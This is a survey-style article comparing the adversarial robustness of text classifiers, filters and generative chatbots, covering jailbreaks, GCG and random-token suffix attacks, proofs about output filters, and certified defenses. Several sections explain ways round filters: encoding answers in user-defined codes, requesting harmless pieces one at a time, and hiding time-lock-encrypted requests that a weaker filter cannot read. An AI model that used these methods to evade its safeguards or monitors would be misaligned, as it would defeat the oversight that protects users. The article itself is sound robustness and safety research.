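# Adversarial robustness of text classifiers relative to generative language models

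## Classifiers, reward models and text generators under attack

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Spammers reword their mail to get past filters, and some chatbot users look for prompts that draw out instructions the chatbot would normally refuse to give. A spam filter is a classifier, and its mistakes are easy to count because every email has a right label. A good deal of careful work on the robustness of language models therefore tests classifiers. Researchers disagree about how much of that work carries over to generative models such as chatbots, and in particular about whether the robustness of text classifiers sets a lower bound on theirs.

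### What each model puts out

A text classifier maps a text to a label, or to a score with a threshold. A spam filter, for example, typically computes a score between 0 and 1 and labels a message as spam if the score is above a chosen threshold. An attacker therefore only needs to lower the score to just below the threshold. A classifier that labels prompts or responses by whether they violate a content policy is called a moderation classifier or guard model.

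A reward model also outputs a number, but usually has no cut-off. It takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers train it on people's preferences between responses, then use the scores to train a generator or to pick the best of several outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes classification, which predicts discrete labels, from regression, which predicts continuous ones. A reward model is closer to regression. Its errors vary in size, since a bad response may score slightly or far above a good one.

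A generator is a language model that writes open-ended text, considered apart from any filters around it. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. Most questions have many acceptable answers and many unacceptable ones. A guarded system is a generator combined with classifiers that check its inputs, its outputs or both, and its robustness can differ a lot from that of the generator alone.

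These models are closer relatives than their outputs suggest, because developers often build classifiers and reward models out of language models. A pretrained language model turns a text into a vector *h*, a list of numbers that sums up what the network has computed by the last token. Its final layer, the unembedding layer, is a matrix *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the prediction is

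P(next token = *v* | text) = softmax(*W h*)ᵥ

where softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. To make a classifier, the developer removes *W* and puts in a much smaller matrix *C*, the classification head, with one row for each label:

P(label = *k* | text) = softmax(*C h*)ₖ

The new head starts with random values, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on labelled examples. To build a reward model, developers often make the same swap but use a head with a single row, which outputs one score.

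Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, turned Pythia models into classifiers by replacing the next-token layer with a classification layer and fine-tuning the result. Pythia is a family of open models that differ in size but share their training data and training procedure. The replacement reduced the smallest model from 14 million parameters to 7.6 million and the largest from 12 billion to 11.6 billion. After one pass over the fine-tuning data, every model classified more than 83% of unattacked examples correctly on every task. A classifier and a generator can therefore start from nearly the same weights, which is one reason to suspect that they share weaknesses. Fine-tuning then makes the two models differ, by an amount that has to be measured.

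A developer can also leave the next-token layer in place, ask the model for a label and read the label off its answer. NIST notes that generative models can do predictive work such as judging the sentiment of a text. A model used this way counts as a text classifier here, whatever its architecture. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) use the term "generative classifier" for a classifier that models inputs and labels jointly, as *p*(*x*, *y*), and finds the label by Bayes' rule, not for a generative language model.

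### Attacks, attackers and a defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err while the correct answer stays the same. If a spammer rewrites an advertisement into a real, friendly note to a colleague, the correct answer has changed, and the filter that lets it through has made no mistake. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a blog post on the same experiments, used only attacks that append a few tokens to a text, partly because a spam email followed by a few odd tokens is still spam.

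A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a generator give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker can write the whole prompt from scratch rather than make a small edit to an existing input, and success depends on the generator's output. NIST's taxonomy accordingly places evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, under predictive AI, and direct prompting attacks, including jailbreaks, under generative AI.

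Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker has little or none and may only be able to submit queries and see the results. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption that evaluators make to test how a system performs in the worst case. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defense.

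Text poses a problem for white-box attackers that images do not, because tokens are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount in whatever direction raises the model's error, but can only change a token by replacing it with another one. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) gets around this by using the model's gradients to shortlist promising single-token replacements in a suffix. It then tries them out, keeps the best and repeats. When used against a classifier, GCG minimizes the loss on the wrong label that the attacker wants.

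Howe and colleagues compared GCG, limited to ten tokens, with a much cruder attack that appends ten random tokens and redraws them until the classifier errs or the budget runs out. The cruder attack needs no gradients, so a black-box attacker could run it. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, coauthor Gleave (2024) called it "really stupid" but surprisingly effective against some models.

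The most important defense in this literature is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacked examples with the correct answers. In the first version of their experiments, Howe and colleagues started with 2,000 clean examples, then added 200 attacked ones, retrained the model and attacked it again in each of up to 30 rounds. Gleave explained that the clean examples stay in the training set because a model trained only on attacked text forgets its original task. An attacked spam email keeps its original label, so nobody has to write or judge new answers for this training.

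### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of cases a model handled correctly before an attack that it handles wrongly after it. For example, a spam filter receives 200 spam emails and catches 190. An attacker then appends a suffix to each email, and the filter misses 57 of the 190 it had caught. The attack success rate is 57/190, or 30%.

The attack success rate excludes the ten emails that got through at the start, because the attacker did not cause those misses. This exclusion is sensible but easy to overlook. If those ten still get through after the attack, the filter now misses 67 of the 200 emails. The same result can then be reported as a 30% attack success rate, a 33.5% miss rate or 66.5% accuracy under attack. The gap between the first two figures is wider for a weaker filter. One that caught only 100 of the 200 emails at the start, and then lost 30 of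 those, would also have an attack success rate of 30%, but it would let 130 spam emails into the inbox.

The attack success rate also doesn't measure how often a filter flags legitimate email. A filter that flags everything catches all 200 spam emails both before and after the attack, so it has the best possible attack success rate, zero, but is useless. Evaluations therefore also need the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags.

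An attack success rate is meaningful only if the attack does not change the correct label. Howe and colleagues built some tasks with a procedure that determines the answer, such as deciding whether two strings in a prompt are exactly equal. For the other tasks, they checked by hand whether the label still held in a random sample of attacked texts. Scoring the attack then requires no judgment, which is much of the appeal of binary classification as a test bed. Gleave described the advantage as not having to debate whether a response was harmful, since researchers only need to check whether a model that was right before the attack is still right afterwards.

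Whether an attack succeeded is again open to debate when the target is a generator. Evaluators can apply the same definition by counting the requests that a model refuses when they are worded plainly but answers when they are placed inside a jailbreak. But someone has to judge whether an answer actually helps the attacker. A response may open with an agreeable sentence and then contain nothing useful, or it may refuse but still reveal part of the harmful instructions. The measured success rate also depends on which requests are chosen and how many attempts the attacker gets.

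In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. Their running example is jailbreaking, but the warning applies even more strongly to comparisons between classifiers and generators. If attacks have a 30% success rate on both spam and jailbreak tests, we can't conclude anything from the match until someone has shown that the two tests count comparable failures.

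### Where the claim comes from

In the first version of their paper, from July 2024, Howe and colleagues mainly studied whether robustness improves as models grow. They tested binary classification because it was "the simplest context in which to study LLM robustness", and left generative tasks for later work.

Howe and colleagues went further in the October 2024 version of their paper. They expected their classifier results to bear on generators, because a developer can always filter a generator's output with a classifier that detects harmful text. Their tasks by then included telling harmful responses from harmless ones, and Gleave said in his talk on 25 October that such a classifier "could obviously be used as an output filter to a model". Howe and colleagues also expected the results to extend to reward models. They had already argued in their July post that more robust models would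 help against reward hacking, in which a "student" model in training exploits the errors of the "teacher" model that scores it.

Howe and colleagues dropped both remarks from the limitations section of the final version, where they defend the choice of classifiers on other grounds. They argue that it is clear whether an attack on a classifier has succeeded, and that the robustness of classifiers matters in itself because moderation filters are often used in security-critical settings. They concede that studying jailbreaks on open-ended tasks requires generative models. They add that some initial experiments on generators gave results similar to those on classifiers, and call for tests on more kinds of generator.

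The deletion shows that the people who ran the experiments ended up making a narrower claim than they had in October. It does not refute the deleted sentence, and anyone can still judge the argument about filters on its merits.

### Three things "lower bound" can mean

Taken literally, the remark about filters concerns a guarded system, in which a classifier checks every response and blocks whatever it flags. A harmful response reaches the user only if the classifier misses it, so the system is at least as robust as its classifier. This holds however the generator would behave alone, even if it would comply with every harmful request.

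Others may mean that classification is easier than generation. A classifier only has to pick one of two labels, so on this view a model that fails at that under attack will surely fail when it has to write a whole response. If attacks on the classifier succeed 30% of the time, attacks on the generator should succeed at least as often. The classifier's result is therefore a lower bound on the generator's *vulnerability* and an upper bound on its robustness, which the phrase "lower bound" obscures. The word "simplest" in the sentence from July adds to the confusion, because it describes the context in which to study robustness, and a setting where robustness is simple to measure isn't necessarily easy to defend.

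The remaining reading of "lower bound" is that trends in classifiers carry over to generators. These trends include whether larger models resist attack better, and how much adversarial training or extra computing power for the attacker changes the outcome. The levels can still differ. For example, a generator might fail twice as often as a classifier at every size, with both improving at the same pace. "Lower bound" is a loose name for this expectation, but this reading is probably the one that matters most to a researcher who wants to learn about chatbots from cheap experiments on spam.

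A hypothetical result shows how different these claims are. Suppose a classifier and a generator made from the same pretrained model face equally strong attacks in comparable tests, and the attack success rate is 40% for the classifier and 10% for the generator. This would be evidence against the idea that generation is the harder task to protect. It would not affect the guarantee about guarded systems, which does not depend on the generator. It would also leave the question of trends open, because it covers only one model size.

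## What can be proved about filters and generators

The guarantee that a guarded system is at least as robust as the classifier that filters its responses follows from simple counting. Let *H* be the event that the generator's response is harmful, and *M* the event that the filter lets the response through. For any attack,

P(*H* and *M*) = P(*H*) × P(*M* | *H*) ≤ P(*M* | *H*)

The left side is the failure rate of the guarded system. The right side is the filter's miss rate on the harmful texts that the generator produces under this attack. The inequality holds because P(*H*) is at most 1.

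### The filter bound in numbers

Suppose an attacker sends a chatbot 1,000 requests and 300 of them yield harmful text. A filter that misses 5% of those texts lets 15 through, so the guarded system fails on 1.5% of the requests, which is within the 5% bound. The attacker then learns about the filter and rewords the requests so that the chatbot gives answers the filter is more likely to miss. If the chatbot still writes 300 harmful texts but the filter now misses 60% of them, 180 get through, and the system fails on 18% of the requests.

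The bound applies only to the chatbot and filter together. The chatbot alone failed on 30% of the requests in both cases, and a better filter doesn't change that rate. Anyone who gets access to the chatbot without the filter receives all 300 texts.

The bound also needs a miss rate measured under an adaptive attack on the whole system. A developer cannot use a 5% miss rate measured on ordinary harmful texts, because the attacker influences which texts the filter has to judge. A request that makes the chatbot write in an odd style to evade the filter may also make it less likely to comply. If only 100 of the 1,000 reworded requests yielded harmful text, a filter with a 60% miss rate would let 60 of those texts through. The true failure rate can therefore be far below the bound, and only tests of the whole system can show how far.

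The bound also applies to single responses. An attacker who succeeds on 1.5% of independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 46 attempts. A low miss rate also means little without the false positive rate.

Under these conditions, Howe and colleagues were right to say in October 2024 that a robust classifier, used as an output filter, is enough to make the guarded system robust.

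### A generator that refuses correctly is a classifier

An argument in the other direction starts with a hypothetical generator that helps with every harmless request and refuses every harmful one, however an attacker words it. Anyone can turn it into an input classifier by sending it a prompt and labelling the prompt "harmful" if the generator refuses and "harmless" if it helps. By assumption, these labels are always correct, even under attack. So whoever builds such a generator has also built a robust input classifier, though using it requires running the generator and recognizing its refusals. If no robust input classifier can exist for some kind of harm, no generator can handle that kind of harm perfectly either.

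The same holds for each error an imperfect generator makes. If a generator refuses 1,000 harmful requests when they are worded plainly, but jailbreaks get it to help with 100 of them, the classifier made from its refusals mislabels the same 100, so both have an attack success rate of 10%.

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, but the classifier made from it labels every prompt "harmful" and has a false positive rate of 100%. The assumption that the generator helps with harmless requests rules this case out. A generator could also stay safe without refusing, for example by answering a request for a poison recipe with first aid advice. That response would be harmless, but converting it to a label would require judging its content. The argument therefore applies to generators that separate harmful from harmless requests by refusing.

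Neither argument relates the measured attack success rates of two separately trained models. In the example at the end of the previous section, attacks succeed 40% of the time against the classifier and 10% of the time against the generator. If the generator also helps with harmless requests, its refusals yield an input classifier that attackers fool 10% of the time. A better classifier therefore exists, but fine-tuning on labelled examples produced one that still fails 40% of the time. Likewise, the 40% rate is informative about a guarded system only if a developer installs that particular classifier as the filter and the rate describes its misses on the harmful texts that attackers elicit.

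Howe and colleagues fine-tuned a separate classifier for each task, so neither argument lets us infer from their results on spam or film reviews how often someone could jailbreak a chatbot built from the same Pythia weights. Experiments would have to determine whether a chatbot's refusals come from something like a classifier inside the network.

### Rejecting attacked inputs instead of labelling them

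Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that allowing a filter to reject an attacked text as suspicious, instead of requiring it to find the correct label, makes the task only slightly easier, at least if computing time doesn't matter. Many researchers had assumed that rejecting such texts would be easier than labeling them.

Tramèr's detector is a classifier with one extra output, "reject". It is robust on an input *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* itself correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within distance ε of *x*. The theorem turns any such detector into an ordinary classifier, which never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input *x̂*, possibly altered, the new classifier does the following:

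1. It runs the detector on *x̂*. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches for any input *x′* within distance ε/2 of *x̂* that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for *x′*.

Suppose *x̂* lies within ε/2 of a clean input *x* on which the detector is robust. The search always succeeds, because *x* itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any *x′* the search finds is within ε/2 of *x̂* and therefore within ε of *x*, so the detector labels it correctly. Tramèr compares this with the standard fact that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. He also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although that detector may reject more clean inputs.

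For a neural network, the search is an intractable optimization problem, so nobody would deploy the new classifier. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit the robustness of image classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector's claimed results therefore deserve suspicion if they imply a classifier far better than any known one, even a slow one. He checked 14 published image detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied such a classifier. One claimed 75% accuracy under attack at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these evaluations had used no adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. Results that came with mathematical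 proof fit the theorem closely. The best certified detector reached 37% at one distance, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

Tramèr's experiments all concern images, but the proof applies to any distance that is a metric. Edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, is a metric. A detector robust to ten edits can therefore be turned into a classifier robust to five. This classifier would be very slow because it would have to search the texts within five edits of its input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token email has about 10³³ variants with exactly five replaced tokens.

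The result is harder to apply to realistic attacks on text. *AdaptDel* (2025), which develops robustness guarantees for text classifiers, notes that edit distance may not be a metric if only some kinds of edit count. If an attacker may only append tokens, as in the experiments of Howe and colleagues, appending can turn the clean email into the attacked one but can't turn it back. The search therefore can't reach the clean email, and the proof fails. Tramèr describes a similar obstacle with stickers placed on images, because sticker size doesn't define a metric either.

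Even with full edit distance, inserting a single "not" can change the correct label, and a classifier that keeps its original label is then wrong. The theorem applies least well to jailbreaks, because an attacker may write the whole prompt from scratch, leaving no clean original from which to measure a distance. For filters against small text edits, the theorem still suggests that detecting an edited text is unlikely to be an easy alternative to classifying it.

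### A theorem that holds for classification and fails for generation

Some differences between classifiers and generators can be proved. A classification task has only a few possible labels, so someone with a reliable way to check answers can solve it by trying each one. The same method fails for writing an essay because there are too many possible essays to try. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses this difference to explain that a theorem about classification does not automatically carry over to generation, because checking and producing answers are equivalent in classification but no clear formal reduction links them in generation.

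Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, turned this gap into a separation. They compare two things that could exist for a given task, a transferable attack and an adversarial defense. A transferable attack is a single procedure that generates inputs that fool every defender within some compute limit and that no such defender can tell apart from natural inputs. An adversarial defense is a single published model that does well on natural inputs and withstands every attacker within some compute limit, either by answering correctly or by flagging the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

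Every classification task that is learnable within a certain budget provably has an attack that beats all weaker defenders, a defense that beats all weaker attackers, or both, provided that the stronger side has roughly the square of its opponents' computing power. Leaving constants aside, the stronger side could perform 10¹² operations and its opponents fewer than 10⁶. For generation, there is a task that has neither when the gap is just below quadratic. On that task, every fixed model of the allowed size can be beaten by some attacker, but a defense that does extra computation after receiving the input succeeds.

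These results rest on cryptographic assumptions, and Gluch and colleagues designed the generative tasks for the proof, so the results don't predict how often anyone will jailbreak a chatbot. But they do show that not everything proved about the robustness of classifiers also holds for generators. Here the difference favors the defender of a generator in one respect, because attackers cannot always use their extra computation to build one attack that works on everybody.

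### Limits on what a filter can recognize

The filter bound is useful only if the miss rate under attack is low, and some kinds of harm are hard for any filter to recognize. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, such as a ban on a list of slurs, from semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts. A program can enforce a syntactic rule by matching strings, but a semantic rule depends on what the text means or does.

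Rice's theorem makes the difficulty precise for computer code. It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. So no filter can block every malicious program a chatbot might write without also blocking some harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose memory and outputs are finite, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

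Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a generator that can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. Such an algorithm can itself serve as the filter. Conversely, given a perfect filter, one can decide whether any text is forbidden by searching for a prompt and a random seed that make the generator produce it, then running the filter on the result. If no such algorithm exists, every filter errs on infinitely many texts, and any filter that blocks all the forbidden ones also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

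A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still have a tiny error rate on the texts that users elicit, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem implies no minimum average error. For some rules, such as a ban on a fixed list of phrases, a perfect filter is possible.

#### Codes and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues offer a different argument that also covers outputs of limited length. A user can ask a model to encode its answer, for instance by shifting every letter three places in the alphabet, and decode it afterwards. The argument rests on two assumptions:

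- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes to it.
- A text counts as forbidden if the recipient knows how to decode it into a forbidden text.

For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some reversible code turns the first into the second. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user has can't rule out that any given output is forbidden text in code, so it must either forbid everything or permit everything.

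The theorem relies mainly on the second assumption, which makes the harmfulness of a text depend on what the recipient knows. Amer and colleagues instead treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, which is why the two results are compatible. The theorem covers only filters that check the output alone. The user normally has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads both the prompt and the response may detect this. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such combined filters, though they expect other attacks to work on them.

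A user can assemble a harmful output from harmless pieces. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but each function within it may be innocuous. A user can request the functions in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. If a filter checks one response at a time, there is no basis for blocking any of them. In the extreme case, a system permits only two different outputs. The user assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other, then asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text takes 8,000 requests.

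The filter bound still holds under these attacks, because each response is harmless on its own and the filter is right to pass it. But the bound doesn't cover the harm from combining the responses. How serious this is depends on what the user already knows. Someone who asks a chatbot only for individual letters must already know the forbidden text, and someone who asks for the parts of a program must know how to fit them together. The bit-by-bit attack also requires a model that follows the instructions reliably and an input filter that lets thousands of strange requests through.

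Several defenses remain possible. A developer can restrict a system to responses that people have approved in advance, which prevents unexpected outputs but makes the model something like a large lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access controls, which limit the data and tools that untrusted text can reach. Amer and colleagues show that supervising a program's actions can succeed where judging its code in advance fails. A monitor that observes every action a running program takes, and can stop any of them, can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, such as writing to a certain file.

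### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in compute can make prompt filters ineffective.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The standard example asks for the value of

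*r* raised to the power 2ᵗ, modulo *n*

where *n* is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver who lacks the primes has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in a row, and can't speed this up by using more processors. The puzzle's creator chose the primes and can take a shortcut.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to such a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. To do this, the attacker runs a language model that writes innocent prompts, but replaces the random bits it uses to choose each token with the puzzle and the encrypted request. Because these bits look random, the prompt looks like an innocent one. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time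 to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

The filter must therefore flag both kinds of prompt at about the same rate. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also catches only about 2% of the attacks. The bound still holds but is nearly useless in this case, because about 294 of every 300 prompts that would each draw out harmful text would pass the filter.

The theorem proves that some model of this kind exists, but not that any chatbot in use behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived. They nevertheless conclude that filtering harmful prompts without access to the model's internals is "in principle, impossible". That goes further than the proof, since a model that never decodes hidden instructions would not be vulnerable to this attack. Still, if a model can interpret an instruction that its filter cannot, an attacker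 can exploit the difference. Putting a filter that uses little compute in front of a capable model makes such attacks more likely. The theorem doesn't cover a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask who would ensure that such a filter was safe and why, if it was, anyone would keep the untrusted model.

The paper also extends the result to other filters. Even filters with far more computing power fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key or the model has a public key, but this requires a model that cooperates with attackers. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them fail against hidden instructions that survive the rewriting, as a robust watermark survives edits.

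Output filters fare better because a response has to be useful to someone. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. But the proof assumes harm that nobody can recognize efficiently. Their example of hard-to-judge harm is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. So the theorem does not weaken the filter bound for a plainly written weapon recipe, although the filter still has to resist attacks in practice. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports an experiment in which the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters received a larger query budget, but then leveled off above zero.

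### Can training alone prevent jailbreaks?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that training cannot make a generator immune to every jailbreak, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They split a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, the wording that asks the model to expand on it, and they let the attacker change only the query. They assume that the concept determines which responses are possible, while the query changes only their probabilities. They also assume that safety training makes harmful responses less likely but doesn't remove them from the set of possible responses.

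In this framework, an attacker succeeds by finding a query that raises the total probability of harmful responses above some threshold. Su and colleagues derive a lower bound on the chance that such a query exists. Glukhov and colleagues cite a similar earlier proof that if a model has any chance of producing misaligned text, some prompt can make its expected output arbitrarily misaligned.

Su and colleagues assume in their proof that a model can still produce harmful responses after safety training. They cite experiments in which researchers obtained varied harmful responses from safety-trained models merely by changing how software draws tokens from the model's probabilities. If a future training method erased the harmful responses, the proof would no longer apply. The proof also covers only the generator, without a filter. A filter can cut the probability of a particular response to zero,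 however the user words the request, so a proof that every generator has jailbreaks would not imply that every system with a filter does.

### Guarantees for classifiers under small edits

Most of the proofs so far establish limits. Work on certified robustness instead seeks to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed on a given input. For text classifiers, *AdaptDel* defines a certificate as a proof that the predicted label stays the same for every text within *r* edits of the original.

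*RS-Del* (2023) obtains certificates of this kind by deleting tokens at random. A spam filter using this method makes many copies of an email, deletes each token in each copy with a probability of 95%, classifies what remains and takes a majority vote. Suppose 99% of the copies of a spam email get the label "spam", and an attacker then appends ten tokens to the email. The random deletion removes all ten from a given copy with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. What remains is then a random copy of the original email, and 99% of those get the label "spam". At least 0.60 × 0.99, or about 59%, of the new copies therefore get the label "spam". This is still a majority, so no suffix of ten tokens can get this email past the filter.

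The guarantee holds for up to 13 added tokens. With 13, at least 51% of the copies are certain to be labeled "spam", but with 14 this minimum falls to 48%. An attack with 14 tokens might still fail, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

Deleting 95% of the tokens makes spam harder to recognize, because the underlying classifier sees only ten tokens of a 200-token email on average. With a deletion rate of 80% it would see about 40, but the guarantee would cover only three added tokens even if 99% of the copies got the right label. *RS-Del* also lets the developer move the threshold for the vote. If 30% of the copies were enough to label an email as spam, the guarantee at the 95% deletion rate would cover 23 added tokens, but the filter would flag more legitimate email.

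*CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method from two labels to several. Because classifying every possible copy is infeasible, it estimates each label's share from a random sample and uses a cautious bound on that share, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

A certificate like this guarantees that certain edits won't change the filter's label, but the label may still be wrong. If the filter mistakes the original spam for legitimate email, the certificate may only guarantee that it makes the same mistake on the edited versions. The guarantee also doesn't cover a spammer who rewrites the whole message.

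*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) applies a similar idea to chatbots, with a method called erase-and-check. It removes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and the shortened versions, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request in its plain form and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens. One of the versions checked is then the plain request, so the method is certain to reject the prompt. This takes 21 runs of the filter. If each run has a 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, the false positive rate could reach 21%. The paper names running time as the method's main limitation and reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the method erases more tokens.

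The guarantee is about the input filter and holds regardless of what the generator does. It protects the generator from certain altered requests, but not from a jailbreak that rewrites the request in a new form.

### Guarantees for what a generator writes

A useful guarantee is harder to state for open-ended text, because there is no single correct output to preserve. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a narrower one in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. For a chatbot with a limited job, such as answering medical questions, they bound the probability that it gives particular responses on other topics. The bound holds for every possible prompt, including jailbreaks written from scratch.

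Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model that they train only on text from the permitted domain. The main model, *L*, proposes a response *y* to a prompt *x*. The system then compares the probability *L*(*y* | *x*) with *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide assigns to the same response without having the prompt. For a response of *N* tokens, the system accepts *y* only if

*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × *G*(*y*)

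where the developer chooses *k*. If the response fails this test, the main model tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system declines to answer. An accepted response can't have been much more likely under the main model than under the guide, so the probability that the whole system outputs *y* is at most

2ᵏᴺ × *T* × *G*(*y*)

The prompt does not appear in this expression, which is why no prompt can raise the bound.

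A good guide makes the bound strict for off-topic responses and leaves permitted ones unrestricted. For example, let *k* be 5 and *T* be 1, and take an off-topic response of 20 tokens to which the guide gives an average probability of 2⁻⁸ per token. Then *G*(*y*) is 2⁻¹⁶⁰ and the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. For a response of the same length on the permitted topic, the guide might give 2⁻³ per token. The bound is then 2⁴⁰, which is above 1 and so restricts nothing.

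Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With *k* set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, 95% of the off-topic samples had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Stricter limits made the system reject more permitted answers. The unrestricted medical model scored 73.4% on a benchmark of questions about medical research. The score fell to 66.7% when Emde and colleagues required a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic sample in their test set, and to 47.7% when they required 10⁻¹⁰.

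Each bound covers one exact response, though, and a harmful answer has an enormous number of paraphrases. Bounding the chance of any off-topic answer would require adding up the bounds for every such answer, which Emde and colleagues call intractable. They use a finite sample of off-topic texts instead, so the certificate for a whole domain is an approximation.

The guide also evaluates responses without their context. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide may not distinguish a correct medical statement from a similarly worded one that means the opposite. VALID can keep a chatbot on its topic, but Emde and colleagues doubt that it can align the chatbot's answers within that topic.

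A certificate for a text classifier covers a few edits to one text, while VALID covers all prompts but only particular responses. It can cover all prompts because it measures each response against the probability the guide gives it, which doesn't depend on the prompt. This test accepts or rejects each response, so it is itself a text classifier, and the guarantee applies to the model combined with this filter. For a general language model without such a filter, Emde and colleagues knew only of vacuous certificates, such as that a given response has a probability of at most 1.

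## Experiments that test classifiers and generators side by side

The proofs do not predict how often attacks will succeed against a classifier and a generator built from similar language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on both kinds of model in one set of experiments. It is the final version of their work on spam filters and other classifiers, with one generative task added to six classification tasks.

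### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues made classifiers from ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Qwen2.5 is a newer and more capable family, and its developers used up to 18 trillion tokens of training text, about 60 times as many as Pythia's. Each classifier learned one task from 20,000 labelled examples:

- Spam: decide whether an email is spam.
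- IMDB: decide whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful and Harmless: decide in which of two conversations a chatbot is more helpful, or more harmless.
- PasswordMatch: decide whether two strings are equal.
- WordLength: decide which of two words is longer.

Most of these tasks are easy for an unattacked model. Even the smallest Pythia classifier got 98% of the emails and 86% of the film reviews right. Helpful and Harmless are much harder. The largest Pythia classifier reached only 61% on Helpful and 69% on Harmless, and guessing would give 50% on either.

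The generative task, StrongREJECT, is a set of harmful requests. Howe and colleagues sent them to the chatbot versions of Qwen2.5, which already had safety training. An attack succeeds if the chatbot answers a request it refused before the attack. GPT-4o judges whether the chatbot has answered.

Howe and colleagues used the two suffix attacks from the first version, GCG and random tokens, and added a third, BEAST, which needs no gradients. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. It draws the tokens from a language model, so the suffix looks less like gibberish. They also checked whether a filter could catch the attack by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. In a sample of 21 texts, the attack raised the average perplexity of only nine and the peak perplexity of only two. Perplexity also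 varied so much among clean texts that any cut-off would have missed many attacks or flagged many clean texts.

### Size alone is an unreliable defense

Larger Pythia classifiers were more robust on average, but the effect depended heavily on the task. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference.

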